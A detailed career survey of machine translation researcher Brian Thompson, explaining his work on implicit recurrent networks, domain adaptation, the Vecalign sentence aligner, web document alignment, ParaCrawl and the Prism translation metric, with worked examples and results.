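# Brian Thompson, machine translation researcher: career and main work

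## Education, research posts and collaborators

Brian Thompson is an engineer and computer scientist who works on machine translation. He earned his PhD at Johns Hopkins University and has worked at Apple and Amazon. Other machine translation researchers know him for software that matches up translated sentences on the web and for programs that score translations. People outside the field mostly know his first-author paper *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), in which he and four colleagues argued that low-quality machine output makes up a large part of the web in languages with little text online. Politico, The Atlantic and Vice covered the paper.

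### Some terms

A neural machine translation (MT) system is a neural network that learns to translate from examples. The network is a very large formula with millions of adjustable numbers. A trained system translates the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* as "We don't speak Italian" piece by piece, calculating each piece from the Italian sentence and the English already produced.

A machine translation system learns from parallel text, or bitext, which consists of sentences paired with their translations, such as an Italian sentence and its English version. A good system needs millions of these pairs. They are easy to find for Italian and English but not for Somali, which is therefore called a low-resource language, one with little digital text from which a system can learn.

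Researchers can find more pairs by searching the web with sentence embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence, designed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. If the lists had only two numbers, *Non parliamo italiano* might get (0.90, 0.20), its English translation (0.88, 0.21), and "The train is late" (0.10, 0.70). A program can then identify the translation by comparing the numbers, without a dictionary. Several of Thompson's projects use LASER, a multilingual embedding model from Facebook researchers.

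Checking translations by eye is slow, so researchers also use metrics, programs that score them automatically. BLEU was the dominant one when Thompson entered the field. It compares the machine's output with a human translation, called the reference:

BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that do, and so on up to four-word runs. BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, give "I don't speak Spanish!" as a bad translation of the Italian sentence. Leaving punctuation aside, two of its four words match the reference, as does one of its three two-word runs, but nothing longer does. A single zero makes the product zero, so the sentence scores 0. Researchers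 therefore normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, where zeros are rare. BLEU's weakness is that a good translation worded differently from the reference also scores badly.

BLEU scores from different papers are also hard to compare. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post, then at Amazon Research in Berlin and later one of Thompson's main co-authors, found that the same English–Finnish system scored 22.04 against one reference translation and 25.25 against two. Changing how the scoring script split the text into words moved some scores by 1.8 points, more than the improvement many papers report. Post released a tool, SacreBLEU, that standardizes these settings.

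Much of this measuring happens at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where teams compete on the same data in shared tasks. The 2025 conference had ten of these tasks (WMT, 2025). *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the main one, in which teams built systems for any of 30 language pairs. A team that chose English to Czech received English texts and sent back Czech translations, which human judges scored from 0 to 100. IWSLT, a sister event, runs similar tasks for spoken language.

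### Electrical engineering and Lincoln Laboratory

Thompson started out as an electrical engineer, with a BS in the subject from Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology and an MS from the California Institute of Technology. He also worked at Rincon Research Corporation, a signal-processing firm. The first firm date in his career is December 2014, when he was third author of a paper from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre in Lexington, Massachusetts. After that, his posts can be dated only by the affiliations on his papers.

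That paper, *The MITLL-AFRL IWSLT 2014 MT System* (Kazi, Salesky and colleagues, 2014), described a joint competition entry by Lincoln's Human Language Technology Group and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The team translated Arabic, Russian, Chinese and Farsi into English, and English into French, and also entered speech recognisers for English and Italian. Five more joint entries followed. The ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's papers, lists all six on its author page *Brian Thompson*, with three for IWSLT (2014 to 2016) and three for WMT (2015 to 2017).

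The field changed its basic method during these years. In 2014 the Lincoln and Air Force team used a neural network mainly to re-rank the output of a statistical system, which assembles a translation from short phrases and their observed frequencies. By 2016 the team was running full neural systems alongside phrase-based ones and combining their outputs. So Thompson learned machine translation on both kinds of system, and on languages of interest to the Air Force.

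The more original piece of work from Lincoln came out in 2017. Kazi and Thompson (2017), in *Implicitly-Defined Neural Networks for Sequence Labeling*, took on a limitation of recurrent networks, then the usual kind for language. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, the hidden state. Each state depends on the current word and on the state before it:

hₜ = f(ξₜ, hₜ₋₁)

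where ξₜ stands for the word at position t. But words often depend on what comes later. In "the old man the boats", a reader learns that "man" is a verb only from the two words after it. The standard remedy was to run two networks, one from each end, and join their results. Each of the two still sees only one side. Kazi and Thompson instead tied every state to both its neighbours:

hₜ = f(ξₜ, hₜ₋₁, hₜ₊₁)

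This change rules out computing the states in order, since each one now depends on the next. Instead, they must be found together by solving a set of simultaneous equations, H = F(H). Kazi and Thompson used Newton's method, which starts with a guess for all the states, measures how far the guess is from satisfying the equations, corrects it, and repeats. The approach reflects Thompson's engineering background. The paper compares an ordinary recurrent network to an initial value problem, in which the start of a path determines the rest, and language to a boundary value problem, in which a change anywhere affects everything else.

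They first tested the network on an artificial task, finding when a random walk begins to drift. When the drift was strong, a standard two-way network did slightly better, with an error of 0.0210 against 0.0226. When it was weak, and the evidence was spread along the sequence, the new network had the lower error, 0.189 against 0.205. They then tested it on labelling words in the *Wall Street Journal* as nouns, verbs and so on. The new network got 97.37% right, compared with 97.28% for the best standard two-way network and 97.33% for the widely used Stanford tagger.

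Those margins are small, and the network needed three to five days of computing on one graphics card, compared with one to three hours for the ordinary networks. Kazi and Thompson noted that above about 97%, errors in the test data become a problem. The random walk is better evidence that the idea works, and the long running time is a good reason why others did not rush to adopt it. *A Survey on Recent Advances in Sequence Labeling from Deep Learning Models* (2020) still described the standard two-way design as almost the most widely used, and listed Kazi and Thompson's network as one of the alternatives.

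The CSAuthors page *Brian Thompson* also lists two speech papers from 2014 among his work, one about distinguishing singing from speech in recordings. They would fit a signal-processing engineer at Lincoln, but they may not be his, because the database does not reliably separate people with the same name. A second page with the same title lists a paper on Arabic that is certainly his alongside namesakes' papers on Bluetooth malware and data privacy.

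### Johns Hopkins

By 2018 Thompson was at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, as both a research scientist at the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence and a doctoral student in computer science at the Center for Language and Speech Processing. A National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship, which the US Department of Defense awards to doctoral students, funded his PhD.

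His adviser was Philipp Koehn, one of the most central figures in MT. According to Machine Translate's short profile *Philipp Koehn*, he co-invented phrase-based statistical translation, and his early contributions include the Moses translation system, the Europarl corpus and work on organising WMT. Koehn joined Facebook's research lab in 2021 but kept his post at Johns Hopkins, where IWSLT (2025) still listed him. He and Thompson worked on adapting MT systems to new subject matter and on Vecalign, a sentence-alignment program that Thompson wrote for the web-crawling project ParaCrawl.

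Kevin Duh, another MT researcher, built the university's 2018 WMT entry with the two of them, covering German–English in both directions and Russian–English. Duh was also first author of a 2020 benchmark of Somali and Swahili translation, written with Thompson, Post and Paul McNamee. They found that older statistical systems and neural ones could perform about equally well with little training data, but that the neural ones needed more careful tuning to do so. Bilingual text harvested from the web significantly improved the neural systems, which helps explain why Thompson spent so much of his doctorate finding such text.

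Huda Khayrallah, an MT researcher who began publishing with Koehn and Thompson in 2018, also worked on the shortage of training data. A training pair normally has one human translation, although many others would be correct. In 2020 Khayrallah, Thompson, Post and Koehn used a second program to paraphrase that translation during training, which let them train the MT system on many acceptable versions. This added 1.2 to 7.0 BLEU points for translation into English in low-resource settings. Khayrallah worked with Thompson again in 2023, on a shared task about choosing training data, and in 2024, on the statistics of evaluating metrics.

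Post's own main project with Thompson was Prism, a metric that also relies on paraphrasing.

### Apple and the Arabic paper

The evidence for Thompson's time at Apple is a September 2021 paper, *Improving Arabic Diacritization by Learning to Diacritize and Translate*, in which he and Alshehri both give Apple as their affiliation. He presented it at IWSLT the following year. The paper is about diacritics, the small marks that show short vowels and doubled consonants in Arabic. Writers usually leave them out, so the same three letters, roughly *ʿ-l-m*, can mean "flag" (*ʿalam*), "science" (*ʿilm*) or "taught" (*ʿallama*). An undiacritized word has 11.6 possible readings on average. A human reader works out the right one from context, and a voice assistant reading aloud has to do the same. Missing diacritics are the main source of errors when software converts Arabic spelling to sound.

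Arabic text with diacritics is scarce, and the training set, from the Penn Arabic Treebank, has only 15,789 lines. Because translation data is plentiful, Thompson and Alshehri trained one network both to add diacritics and to translate between Arabic and English, French and Spanish, in both directions. A tag at the start of each output identified the task. Adding translation raised the amount of Arabic in training from 502,000 words to 138 million. It should also teach the network something about meaning, because translating *ʿ-l-m* into English requires choosing between "flag" and "science".

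A network trained to translate tends to reword its input, and when adding diacritics it sometimes produced a slight paraphrase. Thompson and Alshehri therefore restricted its output at every step to the next letter of the original or a diacritic.

The network got 4.79% of words wrong on the test set, against 7.49% for a similar network trained without translation and 5.90% for the best earlier system the researchers considered a fair comparison. They excluded some stronger published results because the software behind them had been trained on the test data. Translating only into Arabic reduced the error to 5.83%, and translating only out of Arabic reduced it to 5.32%. Translating out of Arabic also gained more from longer sentences. This fits their explanation that translating out of Arabic, unlike translating into it, requires a network to determine what an Arabic word means. The translating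 networks were somewhat larger than the one without translation, which may explain part of the gap between them but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

Thompson and Alshehri then checked a fifth of the test sentences on which the network and the official answers disagreed. The network was right in about 34% of the disagreements, usually because the official text had missing or wrong diacritics. They therefore estimated the true error rate at about 3.15%. The actual rate is probably a little higher, since checking disagreements cannot catch mistakes that the network and the test set share. The estimate also can't be fairly compared with the error rates of earlier systems, which were not corrected in the same way.

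The network still failed on 14.09% of proper nouns and on 13 of the test set's 18 commands, which are rare in news text. It got feminine pronouns wrong 30.3% more often than masculine ones, which Thompson and Alshehri attributed at least partly to masculine forms being more common in the data.

### Amazon

Thompson next worked at Amazon, first at AWS AI Labs, the research arm of its cloud business. His most frequent senior co-author there was Marcello Federico, a specialist in spoken-language translation. The two had belonged to the same small research community for years. The proceedings of IWSLT (2014), which Federico co-edited, include his entry for the Italian institute FBK, Koehn's for Edinburgh, and the entry from Thompson's team, by Kazi and colleagues. Federico was still one of three editors of the proceedings of IWSLT (2025). Between 2022 and 2024 he and Thompson worked together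 on automatic dubbing, translating conversations with several speakers, scoring whole documents, and the web study.

Thompson later moved to Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence organisation as a Senior Applied Scientist, training large language models. He described this role in an undated statement, written while the web study was still a preprint, so probably in the first half of 2024. The latest dated evidence is from November 2025, when he was one of the organisers of the WMT task on evaluating translations and the paper by Lavie and colleagues listed him as "Unaffiliated". He may have left Amazon by then, or he may have done the organising in his own time and preferred not to list his employer.

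## Doctoral research with Philipp Koehn: adapting systems and aligning web text

Most of the papers Thompson wrote at Johns Hopkins deal with a shortage of training data, either for a particular subject or for a whole language. He first worked on adapting existing systems to new subjects, then on finding more text on the web.

### Adapting a system to patents

A translation system trained on news, parliamentary debates and film subtitles does badly on patents. The usual fix is continued training, or fine-tuning, which means training the finished system further on a smaller set of translated patents. In *Freezing Subnetworks to Analyze Domain Adaptation in Neural Machine Translation*, Thompson, Khayrallah and colleagues (2018) used this method to raise a German–English system's score on patent abstracts by 23.0 BLEU points, a very large gain.

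They wanted to know where in the network the improvement happens. They divided the network into five components: the embeddings of the source words, the encoder that reads the source sentence, the decoder that produces the translation, the embeddings of the words already produced, and the output layer that scores candidates for the next word. Then they repeated the continued training, each time freezing one component so that its parameters kept their old values. Freezing the source embeddings did little harm, even though patents are full of new vocabulary. For German and Russian, freezing any one component lowered the score by at most 0.9 BLEU. The loss was larger for Korean, at 3.8 BLEU with the decoder frozen, but there the general system had scored only 2.7 on patents to begin with.

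They also tried the reverse, training one component and freezing the other four. Training only the encoder, which has 3.7 million of the network's 56 million parameters, still gained 20.1 BLEU in German, so the components can largely compensate for one another. Adaptation also changed the parameters only slightly. Random changes of the same size to any one component lowered BLEU by at most 5.5 points.

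The drawback of continued training is that the system gets much worse at everything else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In experiments by Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation*, an English–German system fell from 24.2 BLEU on general text to 5.7 after training on patents. Their remedy was elastic weight consolidation, a method that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had published in 2017 for networks that learn one task after another. It adds a penalty to the quantity that training tries to make small:

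L(θ) = L_patents(θ) + λ × Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢᴳ)²

L_patents is the ordinary loss, which is high when the network gives correct patent translations a low probability. θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢᴳ is its value in the general system, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures how much general translation depends on that parameter. To estimate it, Thompson and his co-authors calculated how steeply the log-probability of the correct translation changed with the parameter, then squared these slopes and averaged them over general training sentences.

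If λ is 1, moving a parameter with an F of 4 by 0.5 adds 1 to the loss, while moving one with an F of 0.1 by the same amount adds only 0.025. Training therefore mostly changes the parameters that are less important for general translation.

Computing the exact value of F, the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, is not feasible because it requires a sum over every translation the network might produce. An approximation that uses only the human translations in the training data avoids this sum, and computing it for half a million sentences took less than an hour on one graphics card. The adapted system is no slower or larger than it was before adaptation.

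The table gives BLEU scores on general text. The earlier remedy, by Dakwale and Monz, trains the network to keep its word probabilities close to the general system's. For both remedies, the scores come from the best setting that did at least as well on patents as ordinary continued training.

| Direction | Before patents | Continued training | Earlier remedy | Elastic weight consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
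| English→German | 24.2 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| German→English | 29.6 | 10.0 | 23.3 | 26.6 |
| English→Russian | 23.3 | 8.1 | 11.8 | 16.8 |
| Russian→English | 28.6 | 10.4 | 21.2 | 21.5 |
| English→Chinese | 39.5 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 24.1 |
| Chinese→English | 43.5 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 28.7 |

The penalty recovered between 54% and 85% of what continued training had lost, a big improvement, but the English–German system was still eight points worse on general text than before it was trained on patents. The method is for people who don't know in advance which texts are patents, or who lack the resources to run two systems. Others could keep a separate system for patents. *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), a survey, describes the method as broadly applied in the field.

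### Vecalign

Adaptation doesn't help when a language has almost no parallel text. The web has some, but as whole pages rather than sentence pairs. Translators merge sentences, split them and leave some out, so the tenth sentence of a translation often doesn't match the tenth sentence of the original. Finding the right pairs is called sentence alignment. Older programs compared sentence lengths, looked words up in a dictionary (as the widely used Hunalign does) or translated one of the two documents first, which requires a translation system.

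Vecalign needs only sentence embeddings. Thompson and Koehn (2019), in *Vecalign*, used LASER to embed every sentence and every short run of consecutive sentences in both documents. They then defined the cost of matching a run x in one document with a run y in the other:

c(x, y) = (1 − cos(x, y)) × n(x) × n(y) / [Σₛ (1 − cos(x, yₛ)) + Σₛ (1 − cos(xₛ, y))]

The cosine, cos(x, y), is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ, so a good match has a cost near zero. The denominator adds up the distances from x and y to randomly chosen sentences of the other document. Without it, sentences whose embeddings are close to nearly everything would look like good matches for all of it. The numbers of sentences in the two runs, n(x) and n(y), discourage large blocks. Without them, the program tended to match three sentences with three when it should have reported three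 separate pairs. Leaving a sentence unmatched also has a cost, called the skip cost, which the program sets using the costs of random pairs.

In this small example with invented costs, the Italian translator has merged two of the four English sentences. The skip cost is 0.6, and the last row treats the second and third English sentences as one run.

| | Il treno è in ritardo. | Aspettiamo alla stazione e piove. | Non parliamo italiano. |
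|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late. | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| We are waiting at the station. | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| It is raining. | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| We don't speak Italian. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| We are waiting at the station. It is raining. | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

The standard way to find the cheapest overall alignment is dynamic programming, which starts with the beginnings of the two texts and builds up. Matching the two sentences about the train costs 0.1. Next, take the first three English sentences and the first two Italian ones. There are four possible last steps:

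- Match "It is raining" alone with *Aspettiamo alla stazione e piove*, for a total of 1.2 (0.1 for the train, 0.6 for skipping the station, 0.5 for the match).
- Skip "It is raining", for a total of 1.1.
- Skip the Italian sentence, for a total of 1.9.
- Match the run of two English sentences with the Italian one, for a total of 0.3.

The program keeps the score of 0.3. Adding the pair about speaking Italian brings the total to 0.4, which is lower than for any other alignment of the two texts.

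But the program has to do this for every combination of a beginning in one text and a beginning in the other. Here that makes 4 × 3 = 12 combinations. Two books of 32,000 sentences each have about a billion, and doubling the length of both books quadruples the work.

Thompson and Koehn got around this by first aligning a rough version of the texts. They averaged the embeddings of neighbouring sentences, halving the length of each document, and repeated this until the documents were short enough to align in full. They then went back through the longer versions one at a time, searching only a narrow band around the path already found. In the example, the rough version has two halves in each language, and the program matches them in order. That is slightly wrong, because "It is raining" falls in the second English half and its translation in the first Italian half. The band has to be wide enough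 to correct such errors.

With documents of N and M sentences and a band of width w, the last pass takes at most (N + M)w comparisons, the pass before it half as many, and so on. The total is at most:

(N + M)w × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2(N + M)w

With their width of 10, the two books need about 1.3 million comparisons instead of a billion, and doubling the books' length only doubles the number of comparisons. They adapted the approach from fast dynamic time warping, a 2007 method for matching two sequences, which nobody had applied to sentence alignment before.

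The standard test was a set of German and French yearbook articles from the Swiss Alpine Club, aligned by hand. Vecalign reached an F1 of 0.90, against 0.85 for the best earlier method and 0.66 for Hunalign with a dictionary. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are right with the share of true matches found. A match counted only if its grouping of sentences was exactly right. The code that Thompson (2019) released includes a more lenient rule that accepts partly overlapping groups. Under that rule F1 was 0.986, so most of the remaining errors were in where a group began or ended.

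To test Vecalign on languages with less data, Thompson and Koehn aligned whole Bibles and used the verse numbers to check the result. Over ten language pairs, Vecalign beat Hunalign by 28 points on average. The gap ranged from 1 point for Norwegian–Somali (0.697 against 0.687) to 57 points for Arabic–Somali (0.634 against 0.067), where Hunalign misaligned long stretches of text. They also realigned noisy web text with Vecalign and trained translation systems on it. These systems scored 1.7 BLEU higher for Sinhala–English and 1.6 higher for Nepali–English than systems trained on Hunalign's output. The Nepali result is more surprising because the LASER model had never been trained on Nepali.

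### Later aligners

Newer programs have overtaken Vecalign in accuracy. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026), which presents a Sanskrit–English corpus, compares Vecalign with Bertalign, a 2023 program that also uses embeddings. Both usually paired the right sentences, but Bertalign generally did better. *OmniAlign* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its sentence aligner on Bertalign's search method.

Large language models have a bigger lead over Vecalign on difficult texts. In *When Do Agents Help?* (2026), Metzger tested seven systems on 452 texts in Pāli, Sanskrit, Hebrew and Tibetan with English translations. Four combined Vecalign with an embedding model, and the best of these recovered 77% of the human editors' pairings. The three that used a language model recovered 93–94%. Part of this gap was unavoidable, because the editors often divided verse in the middle of a sentence and Vecalign can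 link only whole sentences. The gap may disappear on easier texts. Metzger reports that in *AlignAR* (2025), one language model beat Vecalign by about nine F1 points on Arabic–English texts with loosely matching structure, another did about as well as Vecalign, and all methods scored near the maximum on easy text.

Researchers still use Vecalign and borrow from it. *Speech Vecalign* (2025) extends the idea to recordings, and *Climbing the Ladder* (2026) describes a Sicilian–English aligner inspired by it. But Vecalign doesn't work on text that its embeddings represent poorly. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) still counts it among the state-of-the-art methods, but reports an unsuccessful attempt to use such methods on scanned documents in extremely low-resource languages. A language model now looks like the better choice for aligning a few hundred classical texts, but it would cost far more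 than an embedding-based aligner on millions of web pages, which is probably one reason researchers still use embedding-based aligners.

### Matching whole pages

Vecalign can align two pages only after one has been identified as a translation of the other. Most methods at the time ignored the order of the text and compared pages as bags of words or as averages of sentence embeddings. Thompson and Koehn (2020), in *Exploiting Sentence Order in Document Alignment*, started from the observation that a page and its translation should contain roughly the same information in roughly the same order.

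Their method represents each page by 16 embeddings joined end to end. Each is a weighted sum of the embeddings of all the page's sentences, and each gives the most weight to a different part of the page, in order from the opening to the end. Sentences that occur on many pages, such as menu text, count for less. For each French page, the method finds the 32 English pages with the most similar representations. It then uses Vecalign to align the French page with each of them and averages the similarity of the matched sentences, counting unmatched ones as zero. It also lowers the score of sentences that seem to be in the wrong language, because an untranslated copy of a page would otherwise look like a perfect translation.

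The test data came from a WMT 2016 task and included 682,000 English and 522,000 French pages from 203 websites, with 2,402 known pairs among them. The method found 98.5% of these pairs, compared with 96.2% for the best earlier method, which reduced the number of missed pairs by 61%. Even without the Vecalign step, it found 97.1%.

They also trained Sinhala–English systems on text collected in different ways. The system scored 10.46 BLEU with an older way of matching pages, followed by Vecalign, and 11.62 with the new method. A third method ignored pages and searched each website for similar sentences, using the same LASER embeddings. It scored 10.40, so the gain came from using the order of the sentences, not from better embeddings. All three scores are low, and none of the systems would have translated Sinhala well.

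### ParaCrawl

The Sinhala pages came from ParaCrawl, a project that had been collecting parallel text since 2015, mainly in the official languages of the European Union. Thompson wrote Vecalign for the project and was one of 19 co-authors of its 2020 paper. *ParaCrawl* (Bañón, Chen et al.) describes a pipeline that downloads websites, extracts the text, matches pages, aligns sentences and filters out bad pairs.

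They compared three aligners by training translation systems on the output of each. Vecalign gave the best results for German, Czech, Hungarian and Maltese, and came just behind Hunalign for Estonian. Where it led, it did so by only 0.2 to 0.7 BLEU, much less than in the Sinhala and Nepali experiments. With a different filter, based on LASER, Vecalign tied with Hunalign for Czech and Hungarian and moved ahead for Estonian. The aligner's effect seems to depend on the language and on how well the filter cleans the aligned text.

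Release 5 of the corpus had 223 million sentence pairs between English and 23 other EU languages. The paper's discussion of this release mentions sentences aligned with Hunalign and Bleualign, so Thompson's program probably came too late to contribute much to it. Adding the corpus to existing training data raised BLEU scores from 30.2 to 35.7 for Romanian–English translation and from 19.0 to 19.8 for English–Czech, which already had far more data.

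For German, the filter kept 37 million of 5 billion raw pairs, or 0.7%. Bañón and colleagues listed machine-translated text as one kind of noise in web data, a problem Thompson returned to in 2024.

### The 2023 data curation task

In 2023 Thompson and Koehn helped organise a WMT shared task on the whole process, with Khayrallah and three other researchers from Microsoft and Amazon. The organisers gave entrants 3.4 million Estonian and 4.6 million Lithuanian documents from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages (Sloto, Thompson and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Parallel Data Curation*). Entrants had to pick the sentence pairs that would make the best training data. The organisers then trained the same kind of translation system on each selection and compared the results. They avoided English because many tools are tuned to it, and chose two languages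 that are not closely related.

Only two teams entered. Steingrímsson matched documents much as Thompson and Koehn had in 2020, aligned their sentences with the newer program SentAlign, and applied a long series of filters. Nguyen-Hoang and colleagues used a dictionary to re-rank candidate pairs. The organisers' baseline paired each Estonian sentence with the Lithuanian one that had the most similar embedding, if the similarity was high enough. The baseline averaged 19.5 BLEU over the five held-out test sets, compared with 20.1 for Steingrímsson's system and 20.3 for that of Nguyen-Hoang and colleagues.

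A second system from the organisers averaged 22.3 and beat both entries on every test set. It ignored document boundaries and scored each sentence pair by its margin, which is high when two sentences are much more similar to each other than to their other near neighbours. The margin corrects for sentences that are similar to many others, as the denominator in Vecalign's cost does. Schwenk and colleagues had used margins to build ccMatrix, a large corpus relevant to Thompson's 2024 study.

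This seems to reverse the 2020 result, in which matching pages first beat a margin-based search for sentences. But the comparison is indirect, because neither team combined page matching with margin scores, and the organisers expected the entrants' filters to improve their margin system too. The data may also have favoured searching for sentences without matching documents first, because Steingrímsson looked for matching documents within each website, and only 24,319 of the 402,920 sites in the collection had text in both languages.

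## Scoring translations and studying dubbing: work with Matt Post and at Amazon

By 2019 BLEU was starting to fail on the best systems. In *Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation in Many Languages via Zero-Shot Paraphrasing*, Thompson and Post (2020) compared BLEU with human scores for the top four systems in each of the 18 language pairs at WMT 2019. In five pairs the correlation was negative, so BLEU tended to give the better systems lower scores. Four systems is a small sample, but a researcher who relied on BLEU could easily have rejected a good idea.

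### Prism

Their replacement, Prism, uses a translation system to score translations. Thompson and Post trained one network to translate between 39 languages, using 99.8 million sentence pairs. They then had it "translate" a language into itself, such as English into English, although its training data contained no such pairs.

Prism ignores what the network would write. Instead, it takes the machine translation under test and looks up the probability that the network gives to each word, based on the human reference and the words so far. The score is the average of the logarithms:

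H(y | x) = (1/|y|) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Here x is the sentence that goes into the network, y is the sentence being scored and |y| is its length. Suppose the reference is "Hello world" and the machine translation is "Hi world". The network works with pieces of words, but this example uses whole words for simplicity. If the network gives "Hi" a probability of 0.3 and "world" 0.6, the score is (log 0.3 + log 0.6) / 2 = −0.86. Scores closer to zero are better.

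Thompson and Post give these scores for the reference "Jason went to school at the University of Madrid." The last column shows how similar the LASER embeddings of the two sentences are.

| Machine output | H(output \| reference) | BLEU | LASER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | −0.13 | 100.0 | 1.000 |
| Jason attended the University of Madrid. | −0.57 | 41.1 | 0.918 |
| Jason went to school at the University of Berlin. | −1.06 | 78.3 | 0.957 |
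| Jason went school at University of Madrid. | −1.43 | 35.5 | 0.989 |

BLEU and LASER both rate the sentence with the wrong city above the correct paraphrase. The network does the opposite, because "Berlin" is very unlikely when the reference has "Madrid". The sentence in broken English gets the network's worst score, though many readers would probably prefer it to the one about Berlin.

The network penalises added information more than missing information. If the machine had written only "Jason went to school", each of those words would still be fairly probable. Prism therefore also scores the reference given the output, where "at the University of Madrid" would come out of nowhere, and averages the two:

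Prism = ½ H(output | reference) + ½ H(reference | output)

An ordinary paraphrasing program is less suitable for scoring than a translation network because it is trained to change the wording. A translation that matches the reference exactly should get the top score, and a translation network gives a copy of its input a very high probability. Prism usually did better than a version built on an English paraphraser, but the difference was small and rarely statistically significant.

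Thompson and Post tested Prism on the WMT 2019 data, which include human judgments of which of two translations of a sentence is better. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that a metric ranks as the humans did minus the share it ranks the other way. For English–German, Prism scored 0.427, agreeing with the humans on about 71% of pairs, while the best earlier metric scored 0.368. Across the 11 language pairs with a target language other than English, Prism was significantly better than all earlier metrics in seven and tied for best in three. It did badly on the other, English–Gujarati, because the network had no Gujarati training data. In all seven language pairs into English, it tied with the best earlier metric.

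A second version, Prism-src, does quality estimation, which means scoring a translation against the source sentence without a reference translation. It beat every quality estimation system entered at WMT 2019, in every language pair. Prism still scored translations better with a reference in every pair except German–Czech, the only pair where its own network translated better than the best competing system. In other pairs, the network often translated much worse. It was 19 BLEU points behind the best system for Chinese–English, yet with a reference it could still score such systems well, so a metric of this kind doesn't need a state-of-the-art translation model.

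### Can a translation system judge its rivals?

One worry about Prism-src is that it may give unfairly high scores to translation systems that resemble its own network. In *Assessing Reference-Free Peer Evaluation for Machine Translation*, Agrawal, Foster and colleagues (2021) rebuilt that network and measured how close it was to the systems it scored. They found no evidence that closeness biased the scores. They also asked why a network that can score translations reliably should not be used to translate. They argued that scoring and translating are partly separate abilities, since their network was a middling translator or worse in most languages. With a larger network and other changes, they roughly matched BLEU at ranking whole systems, without references.

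A clearer weakness is that Prism, when not trained on human ratings, needs references that a person really wrote. Some supposedly human reference translations contain traces of machine translation. In *Trained MT Metrics Learn to Cope with Machine-translated References*, Vamvas, Domhan and colleagues (2023) tested the extreme case by using error-free machine translations as references. Prism ranked 77.0% of pairs of systems as human judges did when the references were human, but only 64.0% when they were machine-made. BLEU fell almost as far, from 73.8% to 64.7%, but COMET, a popular metric built by training a language model on human ratings of translations, only fell from 69.3% to 68.5%. A version of Prism trained on human ratings fell somewhat less than the original, from 77.1% to 67.9%.

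### Two uses for paraphrases

When Prism's network translates from English to English, it mostly copies its input, which suits a metric but is useless for producing paraphrases. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, added a penalty on copying. Whenever the next word would complete a run of one to four words from the input, the program lowers that word's log-probability by α × n⁴, where n is the length of the run, so the penalty for a four-word run is 256 times that for a single word. An equal penalty for all lengths had made the program avoid every word of the input, which produced clumsy sentences. The user sets α to control how much the paraphrase differs from the input.

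Thompson and Post compared the method with a paraphraser trained on ParaBank 2, a collection of 50 million English pairs made by translating Czech sentences into English and matching them with the original English. With α set so that both programs changed the wording by the same amount, human raters scored the new method 87.5 out of 100 for keeping the meaning and the other paraphraser 81.0, while grammar was about equal. They suspect that translation introduces errors into data like ParaBank's. For example, a Turkish sentence with the pronoun *o* can be translated as either "She went to the store" or "He went to the store", and a program trained on that pair learns that the two mean the same.

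The other 2020 project used paraphrases to train translation systems. In *Simulated Multiple Reference Training Improves Low-Resource Machine Translation*, Khayrallah, Thompson and colleagues (2020) used a paraphraser to generate a new version of the human translation each time a sentence came up in training. At each word, they trained the system to match the paraphraser's probabilities for all possible next words instead of a single right answer. For half of the training, they kept the original translation.

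Their paraphraser was trained on ParaBank 2, not taken from Prism. The largest gain was for Indonesian–English, which rose from 5.3 to 12.3 BLEU with only about 8,000 training pairs. The gains shrank with more data, and for Bengali–English they fell from 3.7 points with 25,000 pairs to 0.1 with 132,000. The method also needs a good paraphraser in the target language, so all the experiments translate into English.

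### Adding context to metrics

Prism, like most metrics, scores each sentence in isolation, and Thompson returned to this limitation at Amazon. A human translator reads the whole document, so a reference sentence may be clear only to someone who has read the sentences before it. Vernikos, Thompson and Mathur (2022), in *Embarrassingly Easy Document-Level MT Metrics*, put the two preceding reference sentences in front of both the reference and the machine output. The network reads all of this text, but the metric scores only the current sentence. They took the context from the reference because a mistake in the machine's earlier sentences could distort the current sentence's score, and tests confirmed that this worked better than using the machine's own output as context.

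They applied the method to Prism, COMET, a version of COMET without references (COMET-QE), and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. Agreement with professional translators' ratings of whole systems improved in 18 of 24 tests. Without Chinese–English news, it improved in 17 of 20, the 85% that the paper emphasises. Leaving that set out is reasonable, because the raters found the human reference there barely better than the best machine translation. But only seven of the 24 differences were statistically significant, six in favour of context. Prism's own network handles only single sentences, so the researchers replaced it with one that did worse without context. Even with context, the replacement trailed the original Prism in four of the six tests.

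Pronouns give the best evidence that the metrics use the context. English "it" can be *er*, *sie* or *es* in German, depending on the gender of the noun it refers to. When that noun was in an earlier sentence, COMET-QE gave the correct pronoun the highest score 40.9% of the time without context and 72.6% of the time with context.

### Metrics outside their training data

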